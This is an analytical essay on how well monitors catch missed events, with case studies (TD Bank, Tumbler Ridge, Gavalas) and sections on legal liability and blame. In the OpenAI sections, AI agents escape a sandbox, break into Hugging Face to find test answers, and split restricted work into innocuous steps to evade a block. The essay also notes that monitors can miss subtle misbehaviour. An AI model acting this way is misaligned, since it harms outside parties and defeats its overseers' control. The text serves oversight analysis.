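OpenAI's main evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. Missing even one reported interaction would have revealed a problem, but flagging them all shows little without the number of reports, which Tarre doesn't give. If there were ten, and they were a random sample of all misbehaviour, a monitor that detects only 74% of it would have a 5% chance of flagging them all. By the same reasoning, flagging all of a hundred reported interactions would suggest a detection rate of at least 97%.

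Employee reports are unlikely to be a random sample of misbehavior. Employees report what they notice, and what is obvious to them is probably obvious to the monitor too. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, half of them blatantly and half subtly, and the monitor catches all the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. Employees notice and report 20 of the blatant cases. The monitor flagged all 20, so checking it against the reports gives a detection rate of 100%, when the true rate is 50%. When two observers' detections have positive covariance, they tend to miss the same events, and checking one observer against the other doesn't reveal those shared misses.

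Subtle cases are a realistic concern. In one session OpenAI described, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction by splitting its work into small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong. An employee who glanced at a few of those steps might well have seen nothing to report. The lack of highest-severity alerts isn't strong evidence either, because a monitor that missed every such case would also produce none.

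OpenAI said it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic and would need more targeted tests to do so. It has tested the monitor on planted cases in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code. The monitor caught every attempt, but OpenAI noted that this task is easier in several respects than monitoring real use.

OpenAI could read a random sample of cleared sessions to test whether its monitor misses fewer cases than it flags. If the monitor had missed 1,000 cases in 20 million sessions, about as many as it flagged, there would be one in every 20,000, and a sample of 60,000 cleared sessions would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding none would be good evidence that the monitor misses fewer cases than it flags, but only if the readers could recognise misbehaviour that the monitor had not. Reading 60,000 records of an agent's work would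 also take far longer than reading as many chats.

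## Case reports of missed events

When nobody samples the items a monitor cleared, the first sign of a missed event is often the harm itself. Investigators then work backwards through the records. Their accounts can show details that error rates don't, such as who read a flag and what that person did next. Their credibility depends on who wrote them. TD Bank admitted the facts of its case in a guilty plea. OpenAI wrote the main accounts of its own two failures, the break-in at Hugging Face and the Tumbler Ridge case. The claim that Google flagged one account 38 times is an unproven allegation from a lawsuit against the company.

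### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, neglect its monitoring programme and file inaccurate reports. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* puts the combined penalties for the bank and its parent company at $1.8 billion. The plea came with an agreed account of events, the department's *Statement Of Facts*.

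From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of TD Bank's transactions never reached its monitoring software. These roughly 14.6 billion transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, included most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that Americans use for wages and bills. They made up a smaller share by value, 74%, because the transactions that the software examined were on average about four times as large.

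The software did not examine the $18.3 trillion in payments, most of which were presumably lawful. Three laundering networks moved about $671 million through the bank, roughly 0.004% of that sum, and some of their activity triggered alerts. Nobody knows how much other criminal money was in the unexamined payments.

One of the networks posed as dealers in jewellery, gold and diamonds and deposited more than $122 million in cash in a single account. The software raised no alert on that account. The bank had switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses in about 2011, intending to adjust them, and left them off until late 2022. The relevant rule would have raised about 161 alerts on the account in 13 months. The network then moved the money to its other TD accounts, and the software did not examine those transfers either. The bank filed no report on the network until law enforcement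 contacted it in April 2022.

TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows that an operator can monitor more transactions and detect almost nothing more. TD customers sent more than $75 billion through Zelle. From August 2020 the bank screened these payments with two rules written for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But a customer could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the rules could almost never flag anyone. The bank still told its federal regulator in 2021 that it was monitoring Zelle. Meanwhile, some TD employees were taking bribes through Zelle, at $50 to $2,500 for each account they opened for launderers.

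Bank employees noticed much that the software missed. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest of the networks and pleaded guilty in 2022, sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day into other people's accounts. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Store staff sent in reports, but the team that received them was understaffed. In August 2020 the team began telling stores that they didn't need to report known customers again unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity.

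In the same year, the executive responsible for US compliance regularly received reports that singled out the network's purchases of bank cheques. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too.

Between 2018 and 2021, the bank also took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so, and the customers concerned moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime. For much of that period, one employee handled the thousands of closure requests that came in each year.

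Much of this happened because senior executives expected budgets to stay flat from year to year, and the bank had to pay people to read flags. The bank made few changes to its rules, almost all of them to reduce the number of flags. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules, so it gave up one of the cheaper ways to find its own misses.

The plea is strong evidence about the bank but weaker evidence about the executives, because the statement does not name them and they were not parties to it.

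### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when agents running on them escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

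OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran its monitors for agent misbehaviour on most of its internal coding work but not on these evaluations. It had also turned off some other safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove a safeguard that blocks the agent, but a weak reason to leave off a monitor that only alerts people.

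Even in the coding work, coverage may have been lower than the 99.9% OpenAI reported in March. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested the monitoring system in place until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language news site. The two figures cover different months, so both could be right.

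Besides the warnings from the misbehaviour monitors, staff noticed odd behaviour as early as May, and ordinary security tools raised several alerts. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
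| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and closed the known gaps, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
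| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated, stopped the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The absence of the monitors is therefore only part of the explanation. On 27 June the responders correctly identified the source of the activity but let it continue, perhaps because hacking seemed less alarming during a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

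### Replaying the incident

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company has since expanded its monitoring. To test the new monitors, OpenAI ran them on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the same figures, but both outlets are repeating OpenAI's.

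Even if the figures are accurate, they are weak evidence of how the new monitors would do against the next incident, because the people who built them knew what had happened in this one. By August, OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall on this kind of behaviour. It said this when describing a review of past runs, but the monitors in the October replay were probably built with the same knowledge.

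The 161 alerts that TD Bank's old rule would have raised also come from a replay. That replay is a better test because the bank wrote the rule years before the launderers opened their accounts, so nobody could have fitted it to their deposits. The equivalent test for OpenAI would be to run its monitors exactly as they stood in early July. OpenAI's August and October claims about how soon an alert would have come are about later versions of the monitors.

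One incident is also a very small sample, and this one was probably easy to catch because the agents wrote out what they were doing in their reasoning. One even wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI says its newest models have more control over what their reasoning reveals, so a later agent's reasoning might reveal less.

Replaying a known incident does not measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that sent an alert every half hour, whatever the agents did, would also have passed this test. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every kind of work, and the company did not give figures for its detection rates.

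According to OpenAI, agents reached the internet in May and again on 8 July. The break-in began on 11 July, so an alert a little over 30 hours earlier would have come on 9 or 10 July. The replay therefore seems to count from a later escape, when other agents had already been online for about a day. Monitors running since May would have had several earlier chances to raise an alert, and the published result doesn't show whether they would have done so.

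The replay ends with the alert, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have read it and stopped the run. On 27 June, people looked into an alert and did not stop the run. Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a run if the responder takes the alert seriously. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, which may be a more important change than the monitors.

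An incident in September is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident tested the whole process from the flag to the response, but a single success does not show how many other escapes the monitors missed.

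### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. After the system flagged the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

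The conversations met the monitor's threshold for human review of the account but not OpenAI's criteria for referral to the police. Changing the monitor's threshold would have made no difference in this case, because the monitor had already flagged the account.

O'Leary's letter also suggests that the criteria were as much at fault as the reviewers who applied them. OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible, to account for users who may be dangerous even if they never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. If the old criteria relied heavily on those details, a reviewer could have applied the criteria carefully and still decided against a referral. The letter does not describe the conversations, so readers can't judge whether another reviewer would have decided differently.

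According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company discovered it today. This is another reassessment made with the outcome known and the criteria rewritten. It doesn't include how many other accounts the company would now refer. Because future attackers are so rare, most of those accounts would probably belong to people who never hurt anyone.

It is also not known whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, since that depends on what the police would have done with the information, and the letter has no evidence on that. Business Today reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over claims that the company could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has admitted that it flagged the account, reviewed it and did not tell the police.

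The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed a second account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary does not say what the attacker wrote on that account or whether any monitor flagged it. If those conversations were dangerous and the monitors gave them low scores, Tumbler Ridge would also be an ordinary miss, but it is unclear from the letter whether this happened.

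### The Gavalas claim

The Gavalas suit against Google alleges that the company flagged an account 38 times and never restricted it. If that is true, the monitor repeatedly detected a problem, and the failure came after the account was flagged.

The count of 38 flags doesn't show what went wrong. It would help to know what each flag meant, whether it was supposed to bring in a person, and whether anyone read it. Companies can also use flags to change how a chatbot responds or to gather statistics, and 38 flags of that kind would be less damning than 38 warnings that a reviewer had dismissed.

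But if the flags were meant for reviewers, 38 separate lapses would be an unlikely explanation. If each flag had only a 10% chance of leading someone to restrict the account, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one restriction would be 98%. Complete inaction would suggest a cause common to all the flags, such as a queue that nobody was reading or a rule that such flags never lead to a restriction.

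### A flag that reached the police

In a Florida case from October 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's safety systems flagged something a woman had written to Claude, the company's chatbot, and passed it to a human reviewer. The reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it to law enforcement. Deputies identified the woman and detained her at home. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a felony in Florida. Business Today's report of the case does not mention a conviction.

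In this case a reviewer passed the flag on to people who could act, which did not happen in the Tumbler Ridge case. Both companies' monitors flagged the account in question, so the different outcomes don't show that Anthropic's monitor is better than OpenAI's. The reviewers may have reached different decisions because the messages or the companies' criteria differed. Sixteen months had also passed since OpenAI's decision, and the shooting had changed what people expected of AI companies. Anthropic says it may share a user's information in limited emergencies, if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Its reviewers have to decide what is necessary, much as OpenAI's had to decide what was imminent.

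Successes are also harder to confirm than failures. The Tumbler Ridge attacker carried out a shooting, so the danger was clearly real. Nobody was hurt in Florida, but that could be because the referral prevented an attack or because the woman never intended one. Even a conviction for making the threat would not show which explanation is true.

### Why low scores are missing from these cases

Nobody has shown that a monitor caused any of the four failures by giving a low score to an input it had examined. Most of TD Bank's transactions never reached its software, and OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not running on the evaluations. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, and Google allegedly flagged the account in the Gavalas suit. The closest cases are TD Bank's Zelle payments, which the software examined and cleared under rules made for much larger sums, and whatever the Tumbler Ridge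 attacker wrote on the second account.

Low scores may be to blame more often than case reports suggest. When a monitor gives a dangerous message a low score, it leaves no flag in the log, so nobody at the company has a reason to connect the message with the harm that follows. Lawyers also look for flags to show that a company knew of a danger, and a company that was warned makes a better news story than software that failed to detect anything.

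This kind of selection could produce the pattern by itself. Suppose that of 100 missed events, 80 had low scores and 20 had flags that nobody acted on properly. If 1% of the low-scored events and 20% of the flagged ones become public, the public will hear of about five cases, and roughly four of them will involve a flag. A reader of the news would think that the trouble usually starts after the flag, although 80 of the 100 events were never flagged. The percentages are invented, but a real monitor can leave most events unflagged, as Epic's first sepsis model did with sepsis cases at the University of Michigan's hospital.

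The four failures also became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. Prosecutors could obtain TD Bank's internal messages. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The attacker's name was in the news when OpenAI found the second ChatGPT account. Published reports would be much less likely to cover a bank that ignored its staff's warnings about a smaller launderer, or a chat service that banned someone who then hurt nobody.

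Press coverage of referrals to the police is selective in a similar way. The Florida case reached the press after an arrest. If deputies had visited the woman and decided that she was joking, they would not have charged her and there would probably have been no article. Published cases therefore can't show how often a reviewer sends the police to someone harmless.

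## Who is held responsible for a missed event

A missed event can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a criminal charge. In American malpractice cases, a jury often decides who was at fault, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge a doctor who was working with software.

### Experiments on blame

Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 people act as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. In one case a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied what participants learned about software that had examined the same images. These are the results for the brain bleed:

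| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about software | Just over 56% |
| The software missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The software missed it too, and has a stated error rate | About 33% |
| The software found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every version. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and so find it hard to forgive a doctor who contradicts it.

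The jurors may also have reasoned sensibly. A bleed that the software missed too was probably harder to see than one it found. In the South Korean study of 454 breast cancers, radiologists found 76% of the cancers that the software had flagged and only 21% of those it had not. If software misses something, that is therefore some evidence that a careful person could have missed it too.

The error rate in the third row is harder to justify as a reason for leniency. It was the false omission rate, the share of cleared images that do show a bleed. When real events are rare, this rate is low even for a poor monitor.

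*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up published in March 2026, used the same brain bleed, which the software had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the software's result in view, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read it first without the software and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33 percentage points).

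The leniency is a little strange, because the radiologist who read the scan twice had missed the bleed twice. Participants may have given credit for effort, or for an opinion formed before the software could influence it, but the experiment did not test why. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI have become too serious for radiologists, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

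Two other experiments concern advice about treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose. Software recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less blame. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with new American participants and added Germans, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

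| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious typo. All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who overruled the software to give an unusual dose. A doctor who rejected unusual advice got no clear benefit from giving the standard dose instead. Tacconelli and colleagues present the American result as a successful replication, and the pattern did hold. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, so it may depend on what people think of AI at the time.

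These results give a cautious professional a reason to agree with the software. A reviewer who worries about being sued would escalate almost every flag, since dismissing a correct one looks worst afterwards. She would also have little reason to search the cleared items, because jurors are fairly forgiving of a miss that the software also made. This weak incentive to search would add to automation complacency.

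It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real trials. Participants in these studies read a short account of undisputed facts and decided alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, argue with each other and often see the image. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist, as saying that once someone points out an abnormality and lay people can see it too, it is hard to convince them that a trained reader should be excused for missing it. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them.

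The vignettes also let participants blame only the doctor, not the hospital that chose the threshold or the company that built the software. The studies therefore show how much blame a doctor gets, but not how people would divide it if they could.

### Laws that require monitoring

A court usually cannot hold anyone liable for failing to monitor unless the law required them to, and laws differ a great deal on this. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run a monitoring programme and report suspicious transactions. Prosecutors could therefore charge TD Bank over the state of its programme without proving that it had carelessly missed any particular launderer. The programme must be reasonably designed, but it does not have to catch everything. The Act also protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report, so a false alarm mainly means paperwork for the bank, though the customer may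 lose an account.

Under American law, by contrast, an online provider must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once it has actual knowledge of it, and can be fined for knowingly failing to. The statute expressly says that providers do not have to search for it. Part of the reason is constitutional. If the government made companies search, courts might treat them as government agents, who generally need a warrant, and could throw out evidence they found without one.

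In the EU, Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments from giving platforms a general obligation to monitor what users store or transmit or to seek out illegal activity. The largest platforms must still assess and reduce the risks their services create, and they will often need monitors to do so.

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to report a danger. In the opinion piece *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante contrasts them with Canadian banks and health professionals, who have legal duties to report certain dangers. OpenAI set its own threshold for police referrals and later applied it to the Tumbler Ridge account. Giansante argues that companies that set their own thresholds, and face no penalty for getting them wrong, will tend not to report.

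If a company has a duty to report but no duty to look, it can reduce its legal risk by looking less. Many providers scan for abuse images anyway, for reasons of reputation and conscience, but those reasons may be weaker for harms that the public finds less shocking.

### Whether a scan counts as knowledge

If a company is liable only for what it knows, its liability can depend on whether it counts as knowing a message's contents once its software has processed the message. EU law exempts a platform from liability for illegal material that users upload, unless the platform knows about it and fails to act quickly. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what kind of knowledge removes this exemption in copyright cases.

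The Court required knowledge of specific illegal acts. According to *CJEU rules on platform liability under copyright law, safe harbours, and injunctions* (2021), the illegality must be "specifically established or readily identifiable". Irish Legal News' *CJEU rules on liability of internet platforms for user uploads* explains that a general awareness of piracy on the platform isn't enough. The fact that software indexes every upload and recommends videos to users isn't enough either. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a platform doesn't lose its exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content.

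Under EU law, a platform can screen every item with software and still not be treated as knowing what is there. That is sensible for items the software clears, since nobody learns anything about a post when it scores 0.02. It is less clear for flagged items, and it seems reasonable to make a flag's legal effect depend on the monitor's precision. If 99 flags in 100 are false alarms, a flag nobody has reviewed establishes very little about the item. But a match with the fingerprint of a known illegal image may make it nearly certain that a file is illegal before anyone opens it.

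American courts have disagreed about whether police can open a file without a warrant because Google's software has already matched it to a known abuse image. One federal appeals court allowed it in *United States v. Miller* (2020). Another ruled against it in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), mainly because no Google employee had looked at the defendant's files before the police did. Both rulings are about privacy, but they disagree on whether a reliable match can replace a person looking at the file.

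In December 2025 the Court of Justice took a different approach in the *Russmedia* case. An anonymous advertisement on a Romanian marketplace had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, using her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her request, but IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, notes that other websites had already copied it. The marketplace had responded well under the ordinary rule about knowledge.

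The Court decided the case under data protection law. It held that before publishing advertisements, a marketplace must identify those containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person the data describes or has that person's explicit consent (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Data protection*, 2025). Marketplaces cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), so a marketplace that does not check is at fault for failing to do so.

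The duty is to take appropriate technical and organisational measures, so a marketplace that screened carefully and still missed an advertisement would have a defence. It is unclear how careful the marketplace must be. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether the obligation is proportionate or even practical for small companies and for platforms with very large numbers of advertisements. Software might recognise a phone number or a sexual offer, but it would have much more trouble determining whether the woman pictured had consented.

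### Whether a flag creates a duty to warn

American law does not generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from California. Lior, a legal scholar, recounts that in 1969 a patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told his therapist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

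In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a mental health professional who has good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most American states now have some version of this duty. In that case the therapist had identified the danger and reported it, so the court was dealing with a failure that came after the report.

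Lior thinks the reasoning could extend to AI companies, which have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists. She also sees serious difficulties. Even clinicians find violence hard to predict, and the staff who read flagged chats are not clinicians. Threats in chats often don't name a target. A company that can be held liable for what it knows may also decide to monitor less. She proposes a narrow duty that would arise only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag.

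The chat service example suggests why human review matters. If the company had to report every flag, the police would get about 10,090 reports a day, or 3.7 million a year, nearly all of them about harmless people. If reviewers passed on all 90 real dangers and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, the police would get about 190 reports a day, almost half of them justified. But under Lior's rule a company could avoid the duty to report by letting software ban accounts with no human review, so legislators would have to require the review as well as the warning.

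The suits over Tumbler Ridge may decide whether any such duty exists in California. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports 41 suits as of 19 November 2026. The plaintiffs are victims' families, survivors, the government of British Columbia and the local school district. They say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

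According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the suits allege that company leaders then vetoed the recommendation. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for a referral and denies that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs hold responsible, had any part in the decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the monitor worked and the reviewers did their jobs, so the fault lies with whoever overruled them.

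Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on the *Tarasoff* duty. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that conversations with a chatbot have the same constitutional protection as books and video games. The lack of a licence is a good defence if the duty belongs to a profession, but a weaker one if the duty comes from having special knowledge of a danger and being able to act on it, which is how Lior explains *Tarasoff*.

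Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cites the shooter's messages. The company claims that usage dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The absence of a named target matters under *Tarasoff*, but the drop in usage has little bearing on a decision OpenAI made in June, five months earlier. Outsiders can't check either claim, because the company wants the full history kept sealed. The province and the school district object that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages.

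The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, may never rule on these questions, because OpenAI has also asked her to send the cases to British Columbia. The company argues that they involve the province's own police, mental health care, schools and gun laws, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The province wants the cases to stay in California and argues that the chat logs and the records of the company's review are in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026). A hearing on OpenAI's request to move the cases is due on 17 December.

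OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder to claim a lack of knowledge about an account that people at the company had read and banned. In the Gavalas suit, the person who died was the user himself, so a duty to warn third parties would not obviously have helped him.

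European law has a rule that resembles a duty to warn. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The service need not identify a victim or judge the crime imminent. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, and whether a company is "aware" of a flag that its monitor raised but nobody read.

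### Faulty software as a defective product

Someone harmed by a miss might do better to sue over the software itself. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province accuses OpenAI of both negligence and designing an unsafe product. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a changing online service, which would put it outside the American rules on defective products.

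That answer won't be available under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, including AI and software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody is entitled to expect a monitor that never misses, so a miss does not by itself prove a defect. Compensation could depend on whether the miss was a random lapse or the result of a blind spot. Suppose a hospital buys software that detects 90% of tumours, and the manufacturer disclosed that rate. A patient whose tumour scored just below the threshold would probably struggle to show a defect. A patient with a common type of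 tumour that the software nearly always misses would have a much better case, particularly if the manufacturer never tested for it.

To prove that the software has a blind spot, a claimant needs test results that only the manufacturer has. The directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The claimant may still have trouble proving causation, because some tumours do not show on a mammogram even in hindsight, and better software might not have found them either.

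The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a business that lost money because its bank's monitor missed a fraud. It probably fits purchased software better than a monitor that a company builds only for its own use. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Where it applies, harm caused by a blind spot that no test could have found might go uncompensated.

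### Excuses and the responsibility gap

A court can make a company pay without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. People usually excuse someone who misses something while paying the attention her job required, such as a radiologist who is searching a scan for nodules and doesn't notice a picture of a gorilla in it. A monitor doesn't have this excuse, because it processed the whole input. But its computation may have responded to the swearing in a message and not to the threat, so it makes little sense to accuse it of knowing about the threat and doing nothing.

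When a company's software fails to flag a message, whether anyone there should have known about it depends on what people did before the message arrived. It is wrong to conclude that the company "read" the message and looked away, when no person there knew what it said, or that the company is excused because its software didn't understand it.

Andreas Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody to blame for what some machines do. He starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. This view works for ordinary machines, because the maker specifies how the machine behaves and the operator decides how to use it. The bank's cash filter is an ordinary machine in this sense, since somebody chose the $10,000 limit and could have worked out that $9,500 would pass. But a system that learns from examples develops its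 own rules, often in a form nobody can read. According to Matthias, neither its maker nor its operator can then predict what it will do, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

The best objection is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each result. The operator of the chat service knows, or could find out, that its monitor misses about 10 conversations a day, even if it can't predict which ones, and it chose to rely on the monitor. Similarly, most people would blame a driver for speeding past a school even though he can't predict which child he might hit.

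Matthias's defenders can reply that the operator often doesn't know the miss rate and may have had no way to suspect a particular blind spot. Even a known risk can be reasonable to take. If the operator tested its monitor properly and spent what it should have on review, a dangerous conversation that the monitor misses may still lead to a death for which nobody is to blame.

That reply seems right, but it makes the gap look less unusual. A carefully tested vaccine can also kill someone, and people generally respond by compensating the family without looking for someone to blame. The product directive does something similar for software. Matthias's gap then covers only blind spots that nobody could have discovered, and an operator should have to show that it tried to find them before it claims that excuse.

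### Operators who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that people find someone to blame too easily when an automated system fails. She compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected, even though the operator had only limited control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

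An accident in Arizona in 2018 fits her description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had earlier reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the woman at the wheel, who had not been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

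The same case supports the main objection to Elish, that operators are sometimes at fault. This operator's job was to watch the road, and she could have braked if she had been watching. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag was shown the evidence and is paid for her judgement. Calling such people crumple zones could excuse real carelessness, and patients would be worse off if reviewers felt that nothing was ever their fault.

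Elish's argument focuses on how much control the operator had. This can be checked by finding out how many flags she had to read per hour, whether she had the authority to stop anything, and whether her employer had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Few people can stay alert while watching a nearly perfect system for hours, so an employer who relies on an operator to do so has some responsibility when she misses something. Elish's argument allows that the operator may be partly responsible too.

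Records also tend to make reviewers easier to blame. When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the log records their name. But an input that the monitor scores low is never flagged, and no log entry names the person who chose the training examples.

### Fault in earlier choices

Accounts of negligence can explain how someone could be to blame for a miss that nobody noticed at the time. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who injures a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know the dose is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals. On one common view, he is to blame for the injury because he is to blame for his ignorance. Philosophers call this tracing because it follows responsibility from the harmful act back to an earlier choice.

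Tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions suits monitors well. A message that scores too low passes in a fraction of a second, with no person involved, but somebody decided earlier which channels the monitor would cover, where the threshold would be and how many reviewers to hire. These decisions take weeks and leave documents, and the people who make them can ask for advice, so they can't plead a moment's inattention. TD Bank made such a choice when it failed to test most of its thresholds, as did OpenAI when it decided to leave its misbehaviour monitors off during hacking evaluations, however blameworthy one judges those choices to be.

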